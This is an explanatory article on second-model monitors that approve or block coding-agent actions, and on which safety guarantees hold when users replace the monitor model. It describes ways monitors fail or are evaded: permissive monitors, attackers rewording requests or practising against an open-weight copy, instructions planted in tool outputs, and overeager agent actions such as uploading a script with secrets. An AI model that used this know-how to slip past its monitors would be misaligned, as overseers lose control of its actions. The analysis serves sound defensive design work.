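# What safety guarantees survive when users can replace the model that monitors an AI agent

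## How one model checks another, and what can be replaced

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to run commands, edit files and call online services. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out the tool calls and applies whatever limits the product has. Traditionally, the harness guards against harmful commands by pausing to ask the user for approval, but people quickly tire of this. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which suggests that many users click without reading.

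Several products therefore use a second model, the monitor, to judge the agent's proposed action. The monitor, which product documentation also calls a reviewer or a classifier, can allow the action, block it or pass it up to the user. Some makers fix which model does this job. Others let the user choose, and the user may well prefer a model that is cheaper or runs on a laptop. It is not obvious what a maker can still promise about the safety feature once the user has replaced the monitor.

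### One upload, from request to verdict

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent why a nightly script keeps failing. The agent reads the script, runs it, and writes a command that would upload the whole file to a public paste site to get a link to share. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a very similar case, adapted from the company's incident log.

The model cannot open a network connection itself. It only produces text that names a tool and its arguments, and nothing happens until the harness acts on that text. The harness therefore checks the command first, and it may have a rule that refuses any connection to that site. This is a fixed rule, which the harness applies in code with the same result whichever model is installed as the monitor. If no rule decides the case, the command is still subject to the sandbox, a restricted space in which the operating system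 limits what a program can access. In Codex, the coding agent of the AI company OpenAI, the sandbox by default gives no network access and confines writing to the active project, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. An upload needs the network, so the agent has to ask for permission.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes what happens next in Codex. The harness compiles a compact transcript, typically the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant commands with their outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It attaches the exact request. The monitor assesses this material against a written policy, can make read-only checks, and returns a verdict with a rationale. A sound monitor would deny the paste-site request because the developer asked for a diagnosis and never mentioned sharing anything, and the script may contain passwords. The harness then does not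 run the command. It gives the agent the rationale and an instruction not to reach the same result by a workaround. The agent might instead quote the failing lines in its reply or ask the developer. After three denials in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews, Codex interrupts the turn.

The monitor only returns a verdict as text, and the harness enforces it. The harness therefore also needs a rule for when the monitor hangs, crashes or returns something unreadable. A harness that fails closed denies the action whenever the monitor gives no usable verdict. In an early version of the Codex monitor, from the code change *Add guardian approval MVP*, a review that failed or ran past 90 seconds counted as a risk score of 100 out of 100, so the harness denied the action. Failing closed does not stop a harmful action if the monitor answers "allow", because that is a usable verdict.

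Most actions never reach the monitor. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report a snapshot of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 went to the monitor, which denied seven. After four of the denials the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. They also explain that OpenAI makes the review a separate model call because training pushes the main agent towards finishing the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle.

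### The parts that can change

Five parts of this arrangement can change more or less independently: the monitor's model, its written policy, the transcript, the rules that determine which actions reach the monitor, and the threshold at which it rejects an action.

An agent's developer can also change the model that monitors it. Claude Code's monitor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic first described its design. By late 2026, Anthropic had changed the default to Claude Sonnet 5 and added a setting that lets users choose another model.

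Anthropic provides a policy template that covers what counts as trusted, what to block and which exceptions to make. Users fill it in with ordinary sentences, much as they would brief a new engineer, and the monitor has to interpret them. Even the rules in the `hard_deny` list, which hold regardless of what the user asks for, work only if the monitor recognises that they apply. For actions that must never run, Anthropic points administrators to `permissions.deny`, which blocks an action before it reaches the monitor. These rules are fixed, so replacing the monitor doesn't change what they block or miss. They match commands literally, so a rule for commands that begin with `git push` does not match the same push written as `git -C folder push`.

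Codex includes tool outputs in the transcript it shows its monitor, while Claude Code strips them, along with the agent's prose, from its own requests to the monitor so that neither a hostile web page nor the agent's justifications can influence the monitor's decision. When Anthropic put the stripped text back, the monitor did worse on a test set of overeager actions, meaning actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Showing the monitor only the commands produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

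Routing rules determine which actions the monitor reviews. Claude Code allows most file reads and most edits inside the project folder without review, and sends most shell commands and web requests to the monitor. Users can add their own "allow" rules. If one of these covers the upload command, the monitor's quality is irrelevant because the command never reaches it.

The threshold is the amount of risk the monitor allows. In the early Codex version, the monitor scored each action from 0 to 100 and the harness approved anything below 80. Claude Code sets the threshold in words, by instructing a fast first check to err on the side of blocking. A second check then reasons at more length about whatever the first one flagged.

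### Counting misses and false alarms

A monitor's recall is the share of dangerous actions it catches, and its miss rate is one minus recall. Its false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it wrongly flags. The table applies the rates Anthropic published for its fast check alone and for both checks in sequence to a hypothetical 1,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous. Dangerous actions are far rarer in ordinary work, but this proportion keeps the counts readable. The counts are rounded to whole actions.

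| Out of 1,000 actions | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous and blocked | 93 | 83 |
| Dangerous and allowed (misses) | 7 | 17 |
| Harmless and blocked (false alarms) | 77 | 4 |
| Harmless and allowed | 823 | 896 |

Both checks get the same prompt except for the final instruction, so the difference between the columns comes from how much caution and how much reasoning that instruction demands. Anthropic accepted ten more misses per hundred dangerous actions in order to be rid of nearly all the false alarms. (The miss rates rest on only 52 real cases, so they are rough.)

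Neither rate depends on how common dangerous actions are, but the share of alarms that are false does. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the two checks together raise at best about four false alarms for each real one. Most of the alarms a user sees will then be false even if the monitor is quite good, so users' complaints don't necessarily mean that it is bad.

### What a swap disturbs

From here on, a swap means replacing the monitor's model while leaving the rest of the product's code and the policy's wording unchanged. The code and policy may still work differently with the new model.

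The cut-off of 80 is set in the harness, so it stays the same when a user replaces the reviewer model, but the score that the harness compares with it comes from the model. If the old model rated the upload at 85 and the new one rates it at 70, the file leaves the machine even though the harness is unchanged. Early Codex had a limited version of this swap built in. When the preferred reviewer model was unavailable, the agent's own model did the reviewing, with the same cut-off of 80.

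The policy's effect also depends on the model that reads it. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or overwritten history, but misjudged whether something the user had said earlier amounted to consent. No policy text can settle that in advance. Trębacz and colleagues report that more powerful models were better both at detecting risk and at working out what the user intended, so a weaker model with the same policy may well enforce looser rules, or stricter and more annoying ones.

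The transcript's length was also chosen with a particular monitoring model in mind. The early Codex harness allowed roughly 10,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) of conversation and another 10,000 of tool evidence. A small model may fail to keep track of that much material. If the transcript includes tool outputs, it can also contain instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page, and some models may follow those instructions while others ignore them.

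Users can also edit the routing rules, even though these are plain code rather than a model. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had let every command beginning with "python" run outside the sandbox, and Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had at least one hand-made "allow" rule for shell commands. Those users were avoiding prompts that they had to answer themselves. It is a plausible guess that they would do the same to avoid a slow or oversensitive monitor. Claude Code partly guards against this by suspending the broadest of these rules while its monitor is on.

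### Who wants a different monitor, and why

Cost is the plainest reason to replace the monitor, because every check sends part of the transcript to a model that someone pays for. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a user finds that the reviewer took far more of a month's 12,092 turns than the models the team had selected, and asks which model it is and whether anyone can configure or disable it. Anthropic stopped charging individual and team subscribers for the monitor's overhead in August 2026, but it still counts separate monitor calls towards usage on enterprise plans and developer accounts. Each check also causes delay, because the action waits for the verdict. LangChain, which makes open-source software for building agents, lets users specify the monitor's model, and its *AUTO_CLASSIFIER_MODEL* describes the separate model as "typically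 faster and cheaper".

Privacy and offline work both favor a local monitor. A monitor on a vendor's servers receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, which defeats the purpose of running an agent locally to keep code in-house. Without a connection, a remote monitor that fails closed blocks everything it was supposed to review. Running the agent's own model locally is already easy, and OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* shows how to point Codex at a model on the user's computer.

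Sometimes the agent and its monitor come from different suppliers and do not work together. Aident AI's *Codex Auto-Review Model Not Found?*, a troubleshooting guide from a vendor of agent integrations, covers Codex users who reach their models through Microsoft's cloud or a custom service where the reviewer model does not exist. For these users, every request to leave the sandbox fails. The guide recommends returning approval to the human and warns against giving the reviewer's name to an ordinary chat model on the service. Someone making that swap would be trying to get rid of an error message, without considering safety. A swap can also be an upgrade, when a stronger model becomes available.

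It matters who makes the change. An individual user chooses for one machine and bears much of the risk, but not all of it if the uploaded script belongs to an employer. An administrator chooses for many people and has stronger tools. In Claude Code, an administrator can impose deny rules in code, but Anthropic says a developer's own exceptions can override some of the organisation's prose rules. A company building its own product has the most freedom. LangChain invites developers to "extend, override, or replace any piece" of its harness, so such a company can remove the fixed rules along with the monitor. Its customers may never learn which model is checking their agent.

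Whoever wrote the code an agent is working on should have no say in which model monitors the agent. LangChain ignores the monitor setting when it appears in a project's own environment file, so that a downloaded repository cannot assign a weaker model to review the commands it leads the agent to issue.

The developer with the failing script has now replaced the product's original monitor with a cheaper one. The maker had advertised that commands cannot reach the network without approval, that an action without a verdict does not run, and that the monitor catches about 83% of dangerous actions. Which of these guarantees does the harness enforce, whatever monitor is installed? Which depended on the original model and are no longer assured? And which of those could the developer or the maker re-establish by testing the new model before relying on it?

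## What a guarantee means when one part can be replaced

Replacing the monitor affects the developer's three advertised guarantees differently. The harness still blocks any action that has no verdict. The 83% figure applied only to the old model, and nobody yet knows the figure for the new one. The network guarantee still holds as written, because the sandbox blocks every connection until an approval arrives, but that approval now comes from the cheaper model.

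Guarantees can be sorted by what makes them true. Some hold because of a fixed rule in the harness's code, and some because the harness always follows a certain procedure. Others depend on a test of one named model, and others apply to any model that passes a stated test.

### Four kinds of guarantee

Fixed rules still work in full when a user replaces the monitoring model. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns a company's written policy into such rules, which then check each tool call in microseconds without consulting a model. On a benchmark of airline customer service, the same rules cut the share of record-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% with one model as the agent, and from 86.9% to 7.1% with another. But the code also enforces a bad rule exactly as written. One rule that the compiler had extracted but not yet checked was meant to require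 authenticating the user before any action, but it blocked every tool, including the two that perform the authentication.

No fixed set of rules can correctly sort all programs into harmful and safe. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no finite blacklist stops every program with a given dangerous behaviour, and *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves that a finite rulebook which never approves an unsafe program must also reject some safe one. Both theorems concern all the programs anyone could write, so they don't rule out a narrow rule such as "no connections to this site", which the operating system can enforce while the program runs. They do mean that no finite set of narrow rules is equivalent to "no harmful commands".

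The maker can still choose which way the rules err. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes a check on model-written programs for a trapped-ion machine. Adversarial tests got past it because it refused only the constructs on a deny-list. An allow-list, which permits only listed constructs, would err by rejecting some legitimate but unfamiliar code instead of admitting unsafe code.

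Process promises cover the steps the harness takes. It sends every action of a listed type for review, denies any action that gets no verdict, and logs each verdict. Replacing the monitor changes none of these steps. Denying an action that gets no verdict applies an old principle of computer security, which Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* calls fail-safe defaults: the system denies access unless it identifies conditions that permit it. Process promises don't cover the quality of the review, so a log can be complete and accurate even when the verdicts in it are bad. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) makes the same distinction for changes that AI agents propose to cloud infrastructure. The gate enforces the admission protocol, but the judgement of what a change means "remains probabilistic and calibration-dependent".

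Fixed rules and process promises both depend on every relevant action passing through the harness. Actions can bypass it even when nobody has changed the monitor. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports a simulation in which three tools for placing records produced an effect that a spatial rule was supposed to constrain, because their calls were never checked against it.

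They also assume that the user cannot edit the harness. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) proves by induction that its system never reaches an unsafe state, but the proof assumes that nobody can alter the safety rules or the trusted code that applies them. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the difficulty with a user called O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara could ever read a file, one has to check whether he has access now, whether he can change who has access, whether he can change who may change it, and so on. The same problem arises with the developer and the failing script, because a rule against the paste site gives little protection if the developer can delete it or the agent can edit the file that contains it. When the harness is open-source software on the user's own machine, its maker can make guarantees only about an unmodified copy.

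A performance figure applies only to the specific model that was tested, with the policy, transcript, threshold and test cases used to measure it. If a user replaces that model, the figure is no longer evidence of how well the monitor performs. The new model might match or beat it, but the maker has no grounds for repeating it.

A conditional promise has the form "any model that passes this test will miss at most a tenth of dangerous actions". When a user swaps in a new model, the promise doesn't cover it until someone runs the test and the model passes. The promise also depends on the test resembling real use. The harness can help ensure that the test is run by treating an untested model as no monitor at all, and denying actions or asking the user about them until the results are in.

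### The weakest permitted model

Suppose a maker lets users install any model from a permitted set $P$, and write $r(M)$ for the recall of model $M$. The maker wants to promise every user that the monitor catches at least a share $r$ of dangerous actions. That promise is true for all of them only if

$$r \le \min_{M \in P} r(M).$$

The maker can therefore promise all users no more than the worst monitoring model in the set achieves. If it offers three models with recall of 95%, 90% and 70%, it can promise at most 70% recall.

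If users can choose any model as the monitor, they can choose one that answers "allow" to everything. Its recall is zero, and failing closed doesn't help because the model still returns a valid answer. The maker therefore can't promise anything about detection, only what the harness itself enforces. For false alarms, the worst case is a model that denies everything, so a maker who wants to make promises about both detection and false alarms has to exclude both of these models.

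In the snapshot that Trębacz and colleagues report, 720 of 10,000 actions went to the monitor. The table assumes that ten of those 720 were dangerous. It compares a monitor with 90.3% recall, the figure OpenAI measured on synthetic cases of overeager actions, with a weaker monitor and with one that approves everything. The last column assumes that a fixed rule already blocks three of the ten, and that each monitor's recall is the same on the other seven as on all ten.

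| Monitor's recall | Expected misses out of 10 | Chance of at least one miss | Expected misses if a fixed rule blocks three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90.3% | 0.97 | 64% | 0.68 |
| 60% | 4 | 99% | 2.8 |
| 0% | 10 | 100% | 7 |

The chances in the third column assume the misses are independent, so the first entry is $1 - 0.903^{10}$. Even the good monitor will probably let at least one action through. The fixed rule removes the same three actions from every row, and it helps most when the monitor is worst.

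The monitor in the bottom row can be worse than no monitor, because in these products the monitor took over approvals that the user used to give. If the user would have stopped four of the ten dangerous actions, a monitor with 60% recall stops two more than the user, and one that approves everything stops four fewer. It is hard to say how many a real user would have stopped. Claude Code users approve nearly every prompt, but the few they refuse could include all ten dangerous actions or none of them.

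Most users want protection, and a monitor is much less of a nuisance than constant prompts, so they are less tempted to replace it with one that approves everything. But some users choose no protection when the alternative annoys them. Trębacz and colleagues describe users who switch to Full Access mode, in which the local environment enforces no rules, and they found one configuration file that always allowed the agent to launch a second copy of Codex with its safeguards off.

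A user can also choose a permissive monitor unintentionally. False alarms are immediately visible because they stop work, whereas a miss usually looks like an ordinary approval. Someone who tries several small models and keeps the least annoying one is therefore selecting for permissiveness. The difference is also hard to notice afterwards. OpenAI's monitor denied seven actions in the snapshot, so a model that approves everything would have changed seven outcomes in 10,000.

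The objection does support a promise about averages. If 95% of users keep a monitor with 90.3% recall and 5% install one with zero recall, average recall across equally active users is about 86%. A maker with good data on its users' choices could honestly publish that figure. It would not guarantee anything to a particular user, and it would go out of date as users' choices changed.

### Requalifying a new monitor

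A maker can restore a promise about detection by allowing only models that pass a test. Requalification means testing the newly installed monitor before relying on the performance promised for the old one.

Suppose a monitor's true recall is $r$, and a tester draws $n$ dangerous cases independently from the kind of work the monitor will do. The chance that it catches all of them is $r^n$. A monitor with recall of 90% or less therefore gets a perfect score with probability at most $0.9^n$. The tester wants this to be no more than 5%, which gives

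$$0.9^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9} \approx 28.4.$$

If a monitor catches all of 29 dangerous cases, we can say with 95% confidence that its recall is above 90%. For a recall of 99%, the same calculation gives $\ln 0.05 / \ln 0.99 \approx 298.1$, or 299 cases. The 95% describes the test rather than the monitor. A model whose recall falls short would pass the test at most one time in twenty.

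A careful user could collect 29 cases, but decent monitors will often fail the test. A monitor with 95% recall has only a 23% chance of catching all 29. One with exactly 90.3% recall would fail about 95% of the time, so OpenAI's own reviewer would probably not requalify on cases like those behind its published figure. With 46 cases, the tester can accept one miss and still support recall above 90% at the same confidence.

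A model that denies everything passes any test made only of dangerous cases, so the tester needs harmless cases too. By the same arithmetic, 59 harmless actions without a false alarm support the claim that the false alarm rate is below 5%.

Testing more models makes it more likely that one passes by luck. Suppose a user tries twenty models, each with a true recall of exactly 90%, on 29 fresh cases apiece. Each model has a 4.7% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one does is about 62%. If the user installs whichever model passes, the test no longer provides the advertised 95% confidence. The tester can retest that model on new cases, or set a stricter standard for each attempt when many models are tested. The cases also have to stay out of the models' training data, which is hard to ensure once a maker has published them.

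### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

Requalification passes or fails the monitor as it is. If the monitor returns a score, as the early Codex reviewer did, the harness can instead keep the new model and move the threshold.

An inherited threshold can fail badly even when the scores are good. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) tests probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, in new settings without retraining them. In one new setting, a probe ranked every unsafe case above every safe one, but with the old threshold its accuracy was 50%, no better than chance. A new threshold, set on 24 examples, raised its accuracy to 97%.

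Conformal calibration is a way of choosing the new threshold that comes with a guarantee. For a monitor that gives riskier actions higher scores, it works as follows.

1. Fix everything that affects the score: the model, the policy's wording and the format of the transcript. *SafeCommit* (2026), which applies the method to agents that act on remembered information, also requires developers to settle the prompt wording and the score weights first. Anyone who edits the policy later has to calibrate again.
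2. Collect $n$ labelled dangerous cases that played no part in building the monitor, and have the monitor score each one.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and decide how many misses, $k$, to tolerate.
4. Set the threshold at the score in place $k+1$, and block every action that scores at or above it. If no scores are tied, the $k$ cases below the threshold are the misses.

Now a new dangerous action arrives. Assume that it is exchangeable with the $n$ test cases, meaning that every order in which the $n+1$ cases might have come is equally likely. Its score is then equally likely to occupy any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking. The monitor misses it only if its score is below the threshold, which puts it in one of the lowest $k+1$ places. So

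$$P(\text{miss}) \le \frac{k+1}{n+1}.$$

With 199 dangerous cases and a threshold that misses nine of them, the bound is 10/200, or 5%. Ties between scores can only make a miss less likely. Even if the threshold misses nothing, a 5% bound requires at least 19 dangerous cases, and a 1% bound requires at least 99.

The argument doesn't require a good monitor. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) apply the method to filters that decide whether a robot's planned movement is safe, and note that the bound holds for any classifier, "even a poorly trained one". A poor classifier typically refuses more safe actions. If a monitor gives dangerous and harmless actions similar scores, a threshold low enough to stop 95% of the dangerous ones will also stop many harmless ones. In the extreme case, a monitor that gives every action the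 same score blocks everything, because every score is at the threshold. Calibration thus makes the most permissive monitor useless, which is a much safer failure than letting dangerous actions through.

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) instead calibrates on safe cases. This bounds unnecessary interventions for any estimator, but a poor estimator then gives less protection. The difference can be large. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) monitored a model's solutions to mathematics problems, allowing about 30% false alarms. A separate verifier model caught over 90% of the wrong solutions, while the solving model's own word-by-word probabilities, which need no extra model, caught around half. A weak monitor can therefore keep a bound on either false alarms or missed failures, but it can't keep both low enough to be useful.

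#### An average is not a promise about one installation

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 199 test cases a tester might have drawn. For the set on the developer's laptop, the true miss rate may be higher. If the scores have no ties, it exceeds 5% in about 46% of calibrations. Schirmer and colleagues distinguish this control "in expectation" from control with high probability, which limits the share of calibrations whose miss rate exceeds the target. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 5%, a tester with 199 cases can allow four misses instead of nine. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that Neyman–Pearson classification, a branch of statistics, used such minimum sample sizes before language-model monitors existed. High-probability control seems the right choice for a guarantee to individual users, though it causes more false alarms.

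The strength of a guarantee also depends on which rate the maker bounds. *CORA* (2026) calibrates a safeguard for agents that operate mobile apps, so that on average at most a chosen share of autonomous actions, such as 1%, are harmful. When dangerous actions are rare, this can be a weaker guarantee than a 5% miss rate. In the example above, only ten of 10,000 actions were dangerous, so a monitor that approved everything would easily meet a 1% limit. Even if the limit applied only to the 720 reviewed actions, it would allow about seven harmful ones, which takes a recall of only 28%.

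#### When real cases differ from test cases

Exchangeability fails if the work changes. Suppose half of the calibration cases are blatant, such as the deletion of a whole disk, and the other half depend on whether the user consented. The calibrated monitor misses 1% of the blatant cases and 9% of the consent cases, or 5% overall. If nine in ten dangerous actions in real use are about consent, the same monitor with the same threshold misses 8.2%. The original calculation was correct, but its assumption no longer holds, and the harness cannot detect this from the scores alone.

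The bound fails more severely when someone adapts to the monitor. It applies to a case that turns up by chance, whereas an attacker can reword a request until it scores low enough to pass. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a defence which is 95% effective on one task is more likely than not to fail at least once in fourteen independent attempts. An attacker who learns from each denial would presumably need fewer. Codex limits repeated attempts by interrupting the turn after three denials in a row, and this rule still works if the user replaces the monitor, because the harness counts the denials. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, at least one of three independent attempts succeeds about 14% of the time. But the rule does not protect against an attacker who knows which open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) the user has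 installed and practises on a private copy.

### Behavioural subtyping

Software engineers have long had to decide when one program component can replace another. The classic answer is behavioural subtyping, which Liskov and Wing set out in *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (1994). Under their Subtype Requirement, any property provable about every object of type $T$ should also be true of every object of a proposed subtype $S$.

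A replacement part can match the original's input and output formats and still break a guarantee. Liskov and Wing compare a stack, which returns the most recently added item first, with a queue, which returns the oldest. Both might have `put` and `get` methods of the same form, so a compiler would accept either, but a program written for a stack is unlikely to work with a queue. A monitor that approves everything would pass the same kind of check, since it reads a transcript and returns a verdict in the correct format.

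Liskov and Wing therefore add rules about behaviour. The pre-condition rule requires the replacement to accept every situation that the original's specification allowed. The post-condition rule requires the replacement's results to satisfy everything that the original's specification guaranteed. A small monitor can break the pre-condition rule if it can't accept transcripts as long as those the old model could handle.

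The post-condition rule is the harder one to use. The harness can check "returns a readable verdict within 90 seconds" each time. "Denies dangerous actions" would be far more useful, but no current language model provably satisfies it, including the one that shipped with the product. Strict subtyping therefore preserves only the properties that somebody has specified and proved. In Liskov and Wing's example, a bag's `get` method may return any item in the bag, so a stack counts as a bag. If a maker specifies a monitor that loosely, very bad monitors will conform.

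### Assume-guarantee contracts

Contracts are better suited to a component that works only under certain conditions. Under an assume-guarantee contract $(A, G)$, the component delivers the guarantee $G$ if its surroundings satisfy the assumption $A$. A replacement is acceptable if it assumes no more than the original contract and guarantees no less. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) gave a general mathematical model of contracts for engineered systems, covering a component's function and other aspects of its behaviour. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Damm and colleagues, 2018) develops the theory at book length.

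A conformal bound fits this form. It assumes that real dangerous actions are exchangeable with the test cases, and it guarantees a limit on misses. A contract for a monitor might also assume English transcripts of at most 20,000 tokens and guarantee a verdict within 90 seconds. A new model that can read only 8,000 tokens does not meet that contract, even if it has higher recall on a benchmark of short transcripts.

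Writing down the assumptions also divides the work. The maker can show that the harness meets the contract's assumptions about length and format, and whoever installs the model can show that it delivers the guarantee. Neither can ensure that the exchangeability assumption holds, because neither controls which dangerous actions will occur. If it fails, the contract no longer protects the user, even though nobody has broken it.

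### The Simplex architecture

Subtyping and contracts require evidence about the new part, but Simplex, an architecture from industrial control, does not. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presents Simplex as a way to upgrade a factory's software while it is running, even if the new module has errors. The paper separates safety specifications, which rule out states that cause damage or injury, from performance specifications such as speed and accuracy. The architecture is meant to stop the new module from violating the safety specifications, even if the module performs poorly.

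*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes three parts: a high-performance controller that does the work but that nobody can verify, a simple safe controller that can take over, and a safety monitor that decides when it must. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives sorting as an example. If engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one, they can let the fast program rearrange the list through an interface that cannot add, delete or alter items. They also set a timer, and a short verified check confirms that the result is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list. The output is correct whatever program they use in place of the fast one, and Sha notes that this is also true if a human does the sorting.

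Sha's aircraft example is the Boeing 777, which normally flies under a sophisticated controller developed for that plane. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that have over 25 years of service, and the plane should stay within the limits that this secondary controller can handle. For the pattern to work, faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the simple parts or stop them from running correctly and on time.

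The Simplex guarantee depends on a trusted checker that stays the same while the part under it changes. In an agent product, the agent is the untrusted part and the monitor is its checker, so a user who swaps the monitor replaces the component the guarantee depends on. Simplex therefore doesn't give agent makers the guarantee they would want, one that holds for any monitor the user plugs in.

The harness could apply a verified check to the monitor's verdicts, and it already does for some properties, such as whether a verdict arrived in time. Sorting is easy to check this way because a few lines of code can confirm that a list is in order, but no comparable program can determine whether the developer agreed to upload the script. If one existed, the harness could use it directly for that decision instead of a model.

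The other option is to limit what an "allow" from the monitor can do. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) restates the purpose of Simplex, for systems with learned components, as constraining a learned component's authority without having to verify all of it. The harness can likewise limit the authority of a replaceable monitor, for instance by capping the number of irreversible actions that may run before a person has to check.

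Wu and colleagues work out what such a cap achieves for an agent that runs in a loop without supervision. They divide unauthorised irreversible actions into those that break a recorded rule, such as a missing permission or a destination outside the declared scope, and those that look legitimate in every recorded respect. A counter in the harness halts the loop once $B$ rule-breaking actions have run. If at most $m$ irreversible actions can run in one round, a round that starts with the count at $B-1$ can raise it to at most $B-1+m$ before the halt. This limit holds for every checker, even one colluding with the attacker.

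For the actions that look legitimate, everything depends on the model. Suppose the checker flags each round that contains such an action with probability at least $\delta$, and a flag stops the loop. The expected number of these rounds is then at most $1/\delta$, so the expected number of actions is at most $m/\delta$. The total is

$$E[U] \le (B + m - 1) + \frac{m}{\delta}$$

however long the agent runs. With $B=3$ and $m=2$, the first part is four actions whatever the user installs. The second part is about 2.2 if $\delta$ is 0.9, 3.3 if it is 0.6 and 20 if it is 0.1. For a monitor that approves everything, $\delta$ is zero and there is no bound. Moreover, $\delta$ has to hold in every round, whatever has happened before, which is a stronger condition than good average recall on a test set.

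Wu and colleagues also ran an experiment close to a swap, in which the agent's own model did the checking instead of a different model. Attacks still succeeded in only 0.1% of 1,000 episodes, while completion of the corresponding harmless tasks fell from 96.9% to 92.9%. These attacks were built to violate conditions that the harness could decide from its records, so the result shows only that the rule-based part works without a good checker. Actions that only look legitimate are ones the operator declared permissible but did not actually want. If the operator declares a tighter scope, the rules will cover some of these actions, and the choice of monitor will no longer affect them.

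## How four coding agents handle a change of monitor

Claude Code, Codex, LangChain's Deep Agents Code and Nous Research's Hermes Agent are all coding agents. In each, a model can approve actions that would otherwise wait for the user. They differ in who chooses that model and in what the harness does when it can't reach the model.

These products change often, so dates matter. The table describes Claude Code as of November 2026 and Codex as of May 2026.

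| | Claude Code | Codex | Deep Agents Code | Hermes Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the monitor | Anthropic where its server reviews actions; elsewhere the user may name a model | OpenAI | The user | The user |
| Default | Usually Claude Sonnet 5, for checks outside server review | A model labelled `codex-auto-review` | The agent's own model | The makers recommend a cheap model |
| Who can override the choice | The user, with one setting to name a model and another to turn off server review | No documented setting for the model; users and administrators can edit its policy | The user, but not a project's `.env` file | The user |
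| If the model is unavailable | Another Claude model replaces the default; with a model the user named, the action does not run | Requests to leave the sandbox reportedly fail | The harness denies the action, and repeated failures go to the user | Not established |
| What never reaches the monitor | Most reads and project edits, actions that the user's rules settle, deletion of critical folders | Anything the sandbox allows; some app approvals, which go to the user | Actions outside the reviewed set | Commands on the blocklist |
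| Fixed rules that remain | Deny rules, the check on critical folders, denial without a verdict | The sandbox, the stop after repeated denials | Denial when the named model is unusable | The blocklist, in every mode |

### Claude Code

Anthropic's version of automatic approval, called auto mode, launched on 24 March 2026. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) noted at the time that its safeguards appeared to run on Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a page on a personal website, reports that they did so even when the session used a different model, so a developer could change the agent's model without changing the monitor.

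By September this was no longer always true. Anthropic had made Sonnet 5 the default monitor, but the session's own model reviewed actions if it was Sonnet 4.6, or if an administrator's list of available models left out Sonnet 5. In sessions on Fable, Anthropic's top line of models, the substitute was an Opus model. Claude Code tried Sonnet 5 on the session's first request in auto mode, then kept whichever monitor it settled on until the session ended. Anthropic could also set a different monitor from its own servers. An administrator who took Sonnet 5 off the list to save money would have replaced the monitor for the whole organisation, perhaps without knowing it.

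On 16 October, Anthropic (2026) added a setting, `CLAUDE_CODE_AUTO_MODE_MODEL`, that let users choose the monitor model themselves. It works from version 2.1.302 and takes a full model ID, including cloud providers' IDs. Anthropic's example sets it to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Sonnet 5 had replaced. Many people already had a monitor they hadn't asked for, because new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans had started in auto mode since 14 August, as Anthropic announced.

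#### Which model judges an action

The model named in the user's setting may still review nothing, because over the same months Anthropic was rolling out server-side review. Claude Code includes the request for a check in the model requests that the session already makes, and the verdict comes back with the response. The user's setting doesn't change which model does this review. For any one action, the order is roughly as follows.

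1. The harness applies the user's allow, ask and deny rules, and approves most read-only actions and project edits itself.
2. If the server reviews the session, its verdict decides.
3. If the server should have reviewed the action but returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, it stops the turn.
4. If the server doesn't review the session at all, Claude Code sends its own request to the model the user named, or usually to Sonnet 5 if the user named none.
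5. If the provider doesn't offer Sonnet 5, or the organisation's policy excludes it, the session's own model reviews the action, or an Opus model in a Fable session.

Steps 3 and 4 can follow from very similar faults in a gateway, a server that many companies run to relay their requests to the model's provider. If the gateway cuts the response short, the verdict is missing and the action doesn't run. If the gateway strips out the request for review, Claude Code treats the session as one the server doesn't review, switches to its own monitor and keeps working. Claude Code shows a notice once the fallback is established, but the notice is about charges and appears only on accounts that pay for monitor requests.

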